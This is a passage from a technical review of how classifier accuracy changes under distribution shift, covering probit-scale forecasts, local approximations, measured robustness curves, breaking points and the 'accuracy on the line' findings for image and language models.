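Suppose the shift moves both class means towards the boundary by a distance δ and leaves the spread of each class unchanged. Accuracy is then Φ(2 − δ), which is 0.977 at δ = 0, 0.841 at δ = 1 and 0.500 at δ = 2. A line through the first two values gives a forecast of 0.705 at δ = 2.

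The probit transform, which replaces each accuracy by the standard normal quantile at that value, removes this error. The three accuracies become 2, 1 and 0, which lie exactly on a line. (Researchers also use the transform to compare many classifiers on two distributions, which is a separate matter.)

The classifier gets a case wrong once the shift δ exceeds that case's distance from the decision boundary. Accuracy at δ is therefore the share of cases that lie further away than δ, and the shape of the curve depends on how those distances are distributed. If they are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, accuracy is Φ(2 − δ). Accuracy would fall in a straight line only if the distances were spread evenly over the tested range.

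The transform helps much less if both classes move in the same direction, as they might if a new scanner made every image brighter. One class then approaches the boundary while the other moves away, and overall accuracy is the average of Φ(2 − δ) and Φ(2 + δ). A straight line through the transformed accuracies at δ = 0 and δ = 1 gives a forecast of 0.791 at δ = 2, while the true value is 0.750. Plotting the transformed accuracy of each class separately gives two straight lines.

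For the noise in the first example, the transform makes the forecast worse. The transformed accuracies at σ = 0 and 1 are 2 and 1.414, and the line through them gives an accuracy of 0.366 at σ = 4, far below the true 0.686. In this example, 1/z² is linear in σ², where z is the transformed accuracy. A tester who knew this could forecast the whole curve from two points, but that requires knowing how the shift acts on the numbers the classifier uses.

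### A local approximation

Another approach is to calculate the slope and curvature at the training distribution from unshifted data. Thams and colleagues do this for shifts in a causal mechanism, such as the rule by which doctors decide whether to order a laboratory test. They require the mechanism to be a conditional exponential family, which means that the distribution of the shifting variable W, given the variables Z it depends on, has the form

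$$P(W \mid Z) = g(W)\exp\!\big(\eta(Z)^{\top}T(W) - h(\eta(Z))\big)$$

Here T(W) is a summary of W, η(Z) is the parameter that the shift changes, g is a fixed function, and h makes the probabilities sum to 1. Every conditional distribution of a yes-or-no variable has this form, with T(W) equal to W and η(Z) equal to the log-odds. The normal distribution also has this form.

In the simplest case the shift adds the same δ to η(Z) for everyone. The expected loss is then approximately

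$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell, T(W)\mid Z)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell, \varepsilon^2\mid Z)\big]$$

where ε is the difference between T(W) and its average given Z. The first-order term compares cases with the same Z. If patients of the same age and diagnosis have a higher loss when doctors test them, then more testing raises the expected loss. The second-order term describes how the slope itself begins to change. A tester can estimate both from an ordinary labelled test set and needs only the loss on each case, not the classifier.

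For a yes-or-no variable, the loss curves because δ shifts the log-odds, and probability is a curved function of the log-odds. Among patients of one age and diagnosis, let p be the share whom doctors test, and let L₁ and L₀ be the expected losses with and without a test. The group's expected loss is pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀, which is linear in p. Its slope in δ is p(1 − p)(L₁ − L₀), and its second derivative is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)(L₁ − L₀), which is zero only if p = 0.5 or L₁ = L₀.

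### The approximation in the laboratory-testing example

Thams and colleagues simulated a population in which half the patients are sick and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. Test results average 0.5 for sick patients and −0.5 for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier uses the test result if there is one and the absence of a test otherwise. They then changed the log-odds of testing by the same amount, δ, for every patient. The table gives the logistic loss, calculated from this description, for a classifier trained on unlimited data.

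| δ | Share tested | True loss | First-order forecast | Second-order forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 16% | 0.692 | 0.590 | 0.754 |
| −1 | 31% | 0.600 | 0.564 | 0.605 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.538 | 0.538 | 0.538 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.549 | 0.511 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.600 | 0.485 | 0.649 |

At the training distribution, slightly more testing lowers the loss. The straight line extends this improvement indefinitely. Its forecast at δ = 2 is therefore the lowest loss in the table, although the true loss there is well above its starting value. The quadratic is accurate to within about 0.005 at δ = ±1, but too high by about 0.05 or 0.06 at δ = ±2. It correctly identifies the largest reduction in testing as the worst shift between −2 and 2, as it did in the simulation.

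For a single variable, the paper bounds the error of the quadratic approximation by δ²/2 times the largest change, between 0 and δ, in the covariance that determines the curvature. The approximation is exact for shifts of any size in one special case, which does not cover classification accuracy. In that case, all the relations are linear, the shifting variable is normal and only its mean moves, and the loss is the squared error of a linear predictor.

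The main alternative is to reweight the training cases, giving more weight to those that would be more common after the shift. This estimate has no approximation error if the weights are right. In a simulation of laboratory testing, it stayed close to the true loss at large shifts, where the quadratic became less accurate. When the mean age of the patients shifted instead, a few cases had very large weights and the estimates became erratic. Thams and colleagues calculate the variances for a simple case in which the loss equals a standard normal variable whose mean shifts. With n cases and a shift of three standard deviations, the variance is about 300,000/n for reweighting and 350/n for the quadratic.

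### Searching for the worst shift

A quadratic is also convenient when many things can shift at once. If each mechanism has its own parameter, δ becomes a list of numbers, and the tester can search for the most harmful combination of a given overall size. This search can be intractable for a general loss curve, but for a quadratic it is a standard problem that existing algorithms solve quickly, even if the surface has several peaks.

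Thams and colleagues tested the search on a classifier that predicted gender from artificial images of faces. They generated the faces from yes-or-no attributes, such as baldness and lipstick, whose associations they could change through 31 parameters. They measured the size of a shift as the square root of the sum of the squared parameters and capped it at 2. Across 100 simulated test sets, the worst shifts found with the quadratic reduced accuracy from 0.912 to 0.874 on average, compared with an average forecast of 0.863. One of these shifts raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the share of young men who were bald from 37.8% to 21.4%.

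Searching with reweighted estimates made the chosen shifts look more harmful than they were. The estimates put accuracy under those shifts at 0.821, but the true average was 0.889, because the search tended to choose shifts for which sampling error made the estimate too low. In 96 of the 100 simulations, the shift it found was less harmful than the one the quadratic found. Reweighting was about as accurate as the quadratic when the experimenters used it only to evaluate the shifts that the quadratic had found.

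Both methods apply only when the shifted distribution contains the same kinds of cases as the training distribution. For example, reweighting clear photographs cannot produce a photograph obscured by snow. If a shift changes how images with the same attributes look, the tester has to make or collect the changed images and measure accuracy on them.

### Measured curves for images

Dünkel and colleagues made such images with a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures by removing noise in stages. For each object class and each kind of shift, they trained a small set of extra weights whose influence they could raise gradually. They could then, for example, add more and more snow to a generated picture while keeping its composition similar. They removed pictures that no longer showed the right object. The scale runs from 0 to 2.5, and the table gives accuracies averaged over the 14 shifts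 for the convolutional network ResNet-50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-B, and a large version of CLIP. The last column extends the line that best fits the first three points.

| Classifier | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Forecast at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
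| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

All three forecasts are too high, and they rank the classifiers in the wrong order. The lines forecast that ConvNeXt-B would stay ahead of CLIP, but it falls behind at 2.5. Fitting the line to later points reduces the error somewhat. For ResNet-50, a line through the points at 1.5 and 2 forecasts 0.75, still above the measured 0.72. The curves resemble the upper part of the toy curve for noise, before it levels off.

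These are averages over shifts with quite different shapes. Dünkel and colleagues define an image's failure point as the smallest scale at which the classifier misclassifies it. If an image that has failed stays failed, accuracy at a given scale is the share of images whose failure points lie above that scale. Accuracy falls in a straight line only if the failure points are evenly spread, the same condition as in the toy model.

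With snow, failures accumulated gradually. With cartoon style, many occurred at about scale 1.5, perhaps because the classifiers began to assign the pictures to ImageNet's "comic book" class. The curve's shape also varied between classifiers tested on the same shift. With painting style, failures rose gradually for DeiT3, a transformer network, but jumped at scale 1.5 for ConvNeXt.

The theoretical paper *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason to expect the curve's shape to depend on the kind of shift. It distinguishes shifts that may alter every pixel, such as a new camera angle, from shifts that alter only some, such as a new background. In its model, when every pixel may change, an image's class remains identifiable only if the shift is moderate and the classes are distinct enough. When only some pixels change, the class remains identifiable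 however severe the shift, so a cow can be recognised even on the moon. This result concerns what a suitable learning method could recover, and a fixed classifier that relies on grass to identify cows can still fail as soon as the grass disappears.

Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, measured how far such curves depart from straight lines. They used the accuracies of human observers and neural networks on a task with 16 object categories, under image changes such as blur, noise and loss of contrast. For each of 285 system-experiment pairs, they fitted a line to accuracy across the ordered severity levels. Their index is the root mean square distance of the accuracies from that line, which is zero for a perfectly linear decline and larger for an abrupt collapse.

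Systems whose answers conveyed the true category more efficiently, as computed from the pattern of confusions between categories, declined more smoothly, with a rank correlation of −0.41 between efficiency and the index. Efficiency also correlated with accuracy (above 0.9), so the two influences are hard to separate, although the association between efficiency and the index survived a statistical adjustment for accuracy. A more uneven trade-off between information and errors predicted a more abrupt decline under noise and blur but a less abrupt one under contrast loss and phase scrambling, so knowing the system alone is not enough to predict the shape of its curve.

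The index has no sign, so it does not show whether a line fitted at mild severities would overestimate or underestimate accuracy. The sample also leaves out experiments in which average accuracy did not fall steadily with severity, including those on rotation and colour.

### A sudden collapse and its units

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a much steeper decline. They studied safety classifiers that flag toxic text by reading its embedding, a list of numbers a language model uses to represent the text. When a company updates the language model, the embeddings change, but the company may keep the old classifier.

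The researchers took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and trained a logistic regression classifier on embeddings of 70% of the comments. They then simulated updates by perturbing the test embeddings by an amount σ. AUROC began between 0.85 and 0.90 and dropped by less than 5% for σ below 0.01. At σ = 0.028 it was 0.4975, no better than chance, and it stayed close to 0.5 as σ rose to 0.10.

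The paper equates σ = 0.02 with a turn of about one degree, which would make this collapse alarming. That is correct for one kind of disturbance in the study, a step of length 0.02 in a single fixed direction. But in the Gaussian version, the experimenters added independent noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The smaller model's embeddings have length 1 and 896 coordinates, so the total length of the noise is about

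$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60$$

Noise with σ = 0.02 turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. A typical coordinate is only about 0.033 in size, so the noise is more than half as large as the coordinate it changes. A one-degree turn would need σ of about 0.0006. The collapse between σ = 0.01 and 0.028 corresponds to turns of between about 17 and 40 degrees.

Sahoo and colleagues also report near-chance AUROC for the largest disturbance in a fixed direction, which is puzzling for another reason. Adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same amount to every score of a logistic regression. The ranking of the comments, and therefore AUROC, should change only slightly, when the embeddings are scaled back to length 1.

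They attribute the threshold to the signal-to-noise ratio, which falls to 2.79 at σ = 0.02. By that formula, the signal in a typical case is still 1.67 times the standard deviation of the noise, so noise would flip only about 5% of such cases. The ratio also declines smoothly as σ rises, so it doesn't explain a sudden drop to chance. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that the classifier divides each coordinate by its spread in the training data, which amplifies noise in coordinates that vary little.

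The shape of the drop is uncertain because at most a couple of measurements fall inside it. The main experiments used six to eight shift strengths up to 0.10 or 0.15, and a finer scan used steps of 0.01. The paper also cautions that real model updates may change embeddings in other ways. The study gives good reason to retest a classifier after an update, but much weaker evidence that a one-degree change would disable it.

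### The scale of the axis

Changing the units can alter a curve's shape as well as its apparent steepness. Degrees are not proportional to σ, and neither are many other reasonable measures of the same disturbance. In the toy model of noise, a tester could plot accuracy against the standard deviation σ, the variance σ², or the number of times σ has doubled. For each scale, the table shows the result of extending a line from the same two measurements, at σ = 1 and σ = 2, to σ = 4, where the true accuracy is 0.686.

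| Horizontal axis | Positions of σ = 1, 2 and 4 | Forecast at σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, σ | 1, 2, 4 | 0.60 |
| Variance, σ² | 1, 4, 16 | 0.39 |
| Doublings, log₂ σ | 0, 1, 2 | 0.71 |

The doubling scale works best here, but it cannot include σ = 0, and a straight line on it would also eventually fall below 0.5. Any steadily falling curve becomes straight if the tester labels each severity by the accuracy lost there. But the tester has to measure the whole curve first, and a second classifier would generally need a different scale.

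The problem also affects the index of Caglar and colleagues. One of their experiments used contrasts of 100, 50, 30, 15, 10, 5, 3 and 1 percent. If these levels are treated as evenly spaced, the step from 100 to 50 is as long as the step from 3 to 1, and the distance from a straight line is not the same as on the percentage scale. In CNS-Bench, raising the setting by 0.5 increased an automatic measure of the shift in only 73% of cases, so even the order of the steps is uncertain for some images.

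When the shift parameter is the share of cases in a mixture, a step of 0.1 always replaces the same fraction of the test set. For changes in a causal mechanism, Thams and colleagues prefer log-odds to probabilities because equal steps in log-odds are more comparable. Adding 10 percentage points may be plausible for an event with a probability of 60% but absurd for one with a probability of 0.01%. They also show that each δ in a uniform shift corresponds to exactly one overall rate, so a hospital can convert the axis into the share of patients tested. This makes the axis easier to interpret but does not guarantee a straight line.

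### The breaking point

A tester can report a range for the breaking point, the smallest shift that pushes performance below a chosen threshold, without assuming any particular curve. Suppose a user of the toy classifier needs an accuracy of at least 0.80. Accuracy is 0.814 at σ = 2 and 0.686 at σ = 4, so the breaking point lies between these noise levels, provided that accuracy only falls as noise increases. Testing at σ = 3 gives 0.736, which narrows the range to between 2 and 3, and the tester can keep halving it. Relabelling the axis would change the numbers at the ends of the range but not the test sets used there.

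In CNS-Bench, ResNet-50's average accuracy falls below the 0.75 threshold between scales 2 and 2.5. CLIP stays above 0.75 throughout, so its breaking point, if it has one, lies beyond scale 2.5.

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, estimated a breaking point for a classifier that predicts whether technology workers have sought treatment for a mental health condition. They fitted a causal model to survey data and used it to generate artificial respondents. In the model, people whose condition interferes with their work are more likely to seek treatment. They weakened this link step by step, as might happen if more people turned to self-help, and kept the classifier fixed. They set the threshold for the breaking point at a precision of 0.70.

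Precision, smoothed over a moving window of 300 respondents, fell consistently below 0.70 when the link was about 35% weaker. With separate samples of 500 respondents at each step, the point at which precision crossed 0.70 depended on how the crossing was defined. Precision first fell below 0.70 at a weakening of 15%, where it was 0.683, but recovered to 0.749 at the next step. The first run of three steps below 0.70 began at 27.5%, but precision rose to 0.717 at 35%.

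Much of this is sampling error. Roughly 275 of the 500 respondents at each step would be flagged, which gives precision a standard error of nearly 0.03, and precision fell only from 0.783 to 0.688 over the whole sweep. Lafrance and colleagues repeated the simulation 50 times with the three-step rule and found an average breaking point of 33%, with a 95% interval from 21% to 44%. They treat the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The interval covers only the randomness of the simulation, so errors in the causal model would add further uncertainty.

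The choice of metric also matters, since recall stayed almost level in the smoothed results while precision fell. When several things can shift at once, there is no single breaking point, because different combinations cross the threshold at different sizes. The worst-shift search can find the most harmful combination at each size. For the face classifier, the average drop in accuracy was 3.8 percentage points at size 2 and 23% at size 8, so a user who needed an accuracy of 0.80 could look for the breaking point in that range. But the quadratic is less reliable at sizes that large, so the tester would need to check its candidates on shifted data.

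## Why do many classifiers fall on one line when two test distributions are compared?

Classifiers trained on the same data tend to get the same cases right and wrong, so a shift that lowers the accuracy of one usually affects the others similarly. This is the most general explanation researchers have given for accuracy on the line. The relation concerns many classifiers and two fixed distributions, whereas each curve in the previous section followed one classifier through many distributions. Researchers have proved that the relation holds for a few simple kinds of model, but not for the whole range of classifiers in which experiments have found it.

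### From a fitted line to a forecast

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many classifiers on data from one distribution. The classifiers differed in architecture, training set size, random seed and optimisation method. The experimenters measured each one's accuracy on two labelled test sets, one ID and one OOD, and plotted the pair of accuracies as a single point. With the probit transform applied to both axes, the points lay close to a straight line:

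$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{OOD}}) = s\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}}) + t$$

To forecast the OOD accuracy of a new classifier, an engineer measures its ID accuracy, transforms it, applies the fitted slope s and intercept t, and converts the result back into an accuracy. Suppose s = 0.9 and t = −0.3. An ID accuracy of 0.90 becomes 1.28 when transformed, and the line maps this to 0.85, which converts back to an OOD accuracy of 0.803. With the same line, the forecast OOD accuracy is 0.676 for an ID accuracy of 0.80 and 0.939 for an ID accuracy of 0.98.

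The transform matters most near the top of the scale, because accuracy cannot exceed 1. In this example, a line through the untransformed accuracies of the first two classifiers would give a forecast of 0.905 for the third, instead of 0.939. Some researchers use the logit transform, which replaces an accuracy with its log-odds and has much the same effect.

### The evidence

The pattern first drew attention when Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They collected new images and followed the original procedures closely. According to Mania and Sra's *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet images, but across classifiers the new accuracies were almost a linear function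 of the old ones.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison to 204 ImageNet classifiers and 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They fitted lines on a logit scale to 78 standard classifiers, which had been trained on ImageNet alone without special measures for robustness. The r², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, was 1.00 for the rebuilt test set, ImageNetV2. It was 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. The fit may be weakest for the last set because it is small and its categories match ImageNet's poorly.

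Miller and colleagues then trained more than 3,000 models and looked beyond ImageNet. The table gives some of their results on the probit scale.

| Training data | OOD test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
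| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects whose pose the model estimates | altered lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW, satellite images | later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, photographs of wild animals, after pretraining on ImageNet | cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, without pretraining | cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

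Nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and kernel machines lay on the same CIFAR-10 line as deep networks, although they work very differently. Longer training, different settings and more training data moved a classifier along the line but not off it. In one test, classifiers trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images still fit the line with an R² of 0.99.

The precision of a forecast depends on how widely the accuracies are spread as well as on R². If the transformed OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5, an R² of 0.99 leaves a typical error of 0.05, or about one percentage point at an accuracy of 0.88. With the same spread and accuracy, the R² of 0.536 for iWildCam models without pretraining leaves a typical error of nearly seven points, which makes their line a much weaker basis for a forecast than the others. For some shifts, such as tissue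 slides from a new hospital, Miller and colleagues found no usable line.

### Effective robustness

The fitted line also separates two reasons why one classifier can beat another on shifted data. It may be more accurate in general, or it may lose less than other classifiers of the same ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues call the second quality effective robustness and define it as the distance above the line, measured in accuracy:

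$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{OOD}}(f) - B\big(A_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

where B is the OOD accuracy that the line gives for the classifier's ID accuracy.

They illustrate the problem with two imaginary classifiers. One scores 0.80 ID and 0.75 OOD, and the other scores 0.90 and 0.76. The second has higher OOD accuracy, but the example line above gives 0.676 for the first and 0.803 for the second, so their effective robustness is +0.074 and −0.043 respectively.

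A classifier can also rise above the line by becoming less accurate on ordinary data, so Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy when a technique is applied to a classifier. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny deliberate changes to its inputs, shows why both measures are necessary. On one video test, which counted a classifier's worst result among several neighbouring frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points. But their average relative robustness, measured on ResNet-50 networks, was −8.5 points, meaning that adversarial training made those networks less accurate on the test on average.

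Most of the robustness techniques tested gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on more varied data, but its gains were small and unreliable. On the natural dataset shifts, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5 points. Another network, trained on 300 million images, had −0.23 points.

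### Separate lines for pretrained classifiers

Pretraining means training first on another, usually larger, dataset. Miller and colleagues compared networks trained from scratch with networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the task's data. Pretraining raised both ID and OOD accuracy. For CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, the pretrained networks lay further up the same line as the networks trained from scratch, but for iWildCam they followed a different line.

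One possible reason, which Miller and colleagues offer only as a conjecture, is that ImageNet photographs show objects from many angles, whereas the iWildCam training images come from a limited number of fixed cameras. A pretrained network may therefore cope better with a camera in a new place. Pretraining would help less with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above. Miller and colleagues also found that weight decay, a fine-tuning setting, affected the iWildCam line, so a forecaster has to match more than the pretraining data.

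They also tested ImageNet networks that had never trained on CIFAR-10, restricting their answers to the CIFAR-10 classes. These networks formed their own line, with a smaller drop in accuracy between the original test set and CIFAR-10.2. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10 itself. The remaining drop suggests that the new images are also harder for these networks.

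### A Gaussian model

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple model with two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The inputs x have d coordinates and follow a normal distribution with mean ym and standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift multiplies m by α, adds a step of length β in a random direction u, and multiplies σ by γ.

A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of wᵀx, so it is right whenever y·wᵀx is positive. That quantity is normal with mean wᵀm and standard deviation σ‖w‖. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(wᵀm / σ‖w‖), and the same calculation after the shift gives

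$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cos(w,u)$$

The last term, which moves different classifiers off the line by different amounts, is small in a space with many dimensions because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one. The cosine is typically about 1/√d, so with d = 100,000, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, the term is only about 0.0016. All linear classifiers then lie very close to a line of slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, an ID accuracy of 0.977 corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 0.919, and 0.841 corresponds to 0.758.

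The derivation requires that w does not depend on u. An adversary who chose the shift after seeing the classifiers could break the relation. Pretraining data that contain information about the shift could also break it by placing a classifier above the line, as happened with some pretrained models.

The model also assumes that inputs vary equally in every direction, which real photographs do not. Noise added equally in every direction does the most harm to classifiers that rely on directions in which the original images hardly vary, so two classifiers with the same ID accuracy can lose different amounts. When Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, the R² was 0.44 with equal noise in every direction and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images. This supports the model's account of why one kind of shift spoils the line, but the theorem covers only linear classifiers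 and normally distributed inputs. It does not explain why nearest-neighbour and random-feature classifiers followed the same line in their simulations.

### Classifiers that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra start from which cases the classifiers get right, and assume nothing about the shape of the data or the kind of classifier. Suppose three classifiers have ID accuracies of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and each is right on every case that a less accurate one gets right. All three are then right on 60% of cases, only the better two on another 10%, only the best on a further 10%, and none on the remaining 20%.

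A shift changes the sizes of these groups. If the two groups of 10% grow or shrink by the same factor, and the classifiers keep their order, the middle classifier stays halfway between the others and the three points lie on a line. If the factors differ, the points no longer lie on a line. In an example from the paper, the first three groups become 50%, 40% and 0%. The OOD accuracies are 0.50, 0.90 and 0.90, so the middle classifier is 0.20 above the line through the other two.

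The proof therefore also requires a limit on the size of the shift. For any three classifiers, this limit restricts how much the frequency of each pattern of right and wrong answers may change, except when all three are right or all three are wrong. Mania and Sra checked 274,560 such frequencies for 66 ImageNet classifiers. On ImageNetV2, the frequencies were between about 0.69 and 1.38 times their ImageNet values, with an allowance of less than 0.01.

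Under these limits, the middle classifier in the example can be at most 0.055 from the line through the other two. If the three made their mistakes independently, a shift within the same limits could put it 0.163 away. This guarantee therefore requires both similar classifiers and a moderate shift.

Real classifiers come fairly close to the assumed ordering. For 76% of pairs, the less accurate classifier was right and the more accurate one wrong on fewer than 5% of images, and no pair reached 9%. If classifiers with accuracies of 0.60 and 0.70 made independent mistakes, this would happen on 18% of images (0.60 × 0.30).

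The argument guarantees only an approximate line and gives no reason to prefer the probit transform. For the 66 classifiers, a line fitted to the untransformed accuracies had an R² of 0.988 and a largest error of 0.044. The probit transform improved these to 0.998 and 0.01. But two line segments joined at a bend reached an R² of 0.997 without any transform.

Mania and Sra leave open whether classifiers are so similar because of their training data, their design or something else. Their limit on the shift is also hard to check in advance, because the frequencies depend on which answers are right. A tester would need labels from both distributions, and could use those labels to fit the line directly.

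### Proofs for regression and linear models

Two other groups derived the similarity from the training process instead of assuming it. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, studied random-feature regression. The model is a network with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the output layer. It predicts a number and is scored by squared error. They studied covariate shift, which changes the distribution of the inputs but not how the label depends on them.

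They let the number of training examples, input dimensions and hidden units grow without limit in fixed proportions. For models with more hidden units than training examples and no regularisation (a penalty on large weights), they proved that

$$E_{\text{OOD}} = E_0 + S\,E_{\text{ID}}$$

where E is the expected squared error. The constants E₀ and S do not depend on the number of hidden units, so widening the network moves it along an exact line. S is at least 1 for a hard shift, which moves variation away from the directions in which the training inputs varied most, and at most 1 for an easy shift.

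As a rough comparison, they plotted ImageNet classifiers on two variants of ImageNetV2. The slope was 1.37 for greyscale images and 0.95 for images on which human annotators agreed strongly. The direction fits the theory, but these slopes are for accuracy, which the theorem does not cover. The longer version of the paper, *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021), notes that the relation is only approximate with regularisation and clearly fails for models with too few hidden units.

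*Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2024) analyzes the classification errors of linear classifiers trained with a ridge penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. When the amount of data and the number of dimensions are both very large, the trained weights are a multiple of the true weights plus random noise. More data, a stronger penalty, noisier labels or a different training loss changes only the size of the multiple and the size of the noise. The error rate depends on the ratio of these two sizes, so the ID error determines the ratio, which determines the OOD error.

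If the shifted inputs vary only in directions that the training data covered, the relation between the error rates R is

$$\log\tan(\pi R_{\text{OOD}}) = \log\tan(\pi R_{\text{ID}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log h$$

where h measures how hard the shift is, and is above 1 if the shift amplifies features that the classifier learned poorly. With h = 5, ID error rates of 5%, 10% and 20% go with OOD error rates of 11%, 20% and 32%. If the shifted data also contain directions absent from training, some OOD error remains even when the ID error approaches zero.

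This transform closely resembles the probit of twice the error rate, and LeJeune and colleagues see this resemblance as a link to the lines that Miller and colleagues found. However, in the theory that uses this transform, the shift moves the intercept and leaves the slope at 1, whereas in the Gaussian model it changes the slope and leaves the intercept near zero.

The result covers error rates but not every measure of performance. In simulations, logistic loss and hinge loss (another common training loss) on shifted data were not functions of their ID values. Penalties other than ridge preserve the relation only for some shifts. The theory also predicts a separate curve for each set of features, which is supported by an experiment in which LeJeune and colleagues trained seven deep networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits and tested them on a harder digit collection as training progressed.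 The networks followed different curves, and the formula fitted all of them well except ResNet-50's.

Both theorems explain why variants of one model move along a line, but not why nearest-neighbour classifiers and deep networks fall on the same line on CIFAR-10. Mania and Sra's argument covers such different classifiers, but only if their mistakes are already known to be similar.

### New classifiers and new shifts

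The slope and intercept of the line depend on which two distributions are compared. In the Gaussian model, for instance, the slope α/γ does not depend on the classifier. Once the line for a shift has been fitted to other classifiers, an ID test is enough to predict the OOD accuracy of a new classifier from the same group.

A new shift has its own line, which cannot be determined from a classifier's ID accuracy alone. For the classifier with an ID accuracy of 0.90, the example line gave a forecast OOD accuracy of 0.803. A line with the same slope but an intercept of −1 would give 0.56. Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the relation cannot be used to estimate OOD accuracy without labelled OOD data. They propose using the agreement between classifiers on unlabelled data instead.

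Good performance under one shift also does not guarantee good performance under another. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes, such as noise and blur, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Even a stronger version of the same shift is a new distribution, and Dünkel and colleagues found that the ranking of the classifiers they tested changed with the shift's strength.

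Mixture families are an exception, because there the two linear relations can be combined. Suppose a tester knows the line between the components P₀ and P₁, and a new classifier has accuracy A₀ on P₀. Its forecast on the mixture with share θ of P₁ is

$$A_\theta = (1-\theta)A_0 + \theta\,\Phi\big(s\,\Phi^{-1}(A_0)+t\big)$$

Using the example line, a classifier that scores 0.90 on P₀ is forecast to score 0.852 on an equal mixture of P₀ and P₁. The tester can forecast the whole sweep this way, even if nobody has tested the classifier on P₁. Any error in the line's prediction for P₁ is multiplied by θ in the forecast.

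### Tests on language and vision-language models

Recent results fit a separate line for each body of training data better than one line for all models. The largest test on language models is by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They compared losses instead of accuracies. One axis showed the loss on general text and the other showed the loss on the correct answers to test questions, such as questions about science or everyday situations. The points followed a shifted power law:

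$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

Here E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given data can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. The relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes once those minimum losses are subtracted. The loss followed this law even on a set of hard science questions where one model's accuracy never rose above chance. The law fitted less well for some models early in training, when their losses were high.

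The experimenters then changed one ingredient of training at a time. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from one dataset moved it slightly. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had little or no effect. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, which has a very different design, also changed little. This suggests that shared data matter more than shared design in making models behave alike, which bears on the question Mania and Sra left open.

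Unlike the image experiments, this study had no clean division between ID and OOD data. The two main models that the experimenters trained themselves had about 420 million parameters, few by current standards, although they also trained versions with other depths and widths. The study examined models after pretraining alone, without the further training that turns them into assistants or agents. The study is good evidence that the relation extends to language models, but not that one curve would cover today's commercial systems, whose training data differ and are often secret.

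Vision-language models can also fall off the line that other classifiers follow. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, and Mania and Sra described it as the only model at the time with improved robustness on ImageNetV2. They guessed that its mistakes differ from those of earlier classifiers. On CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues found two CLIP models slightly above the line. In both cases, a forecast from the line would have been too low.

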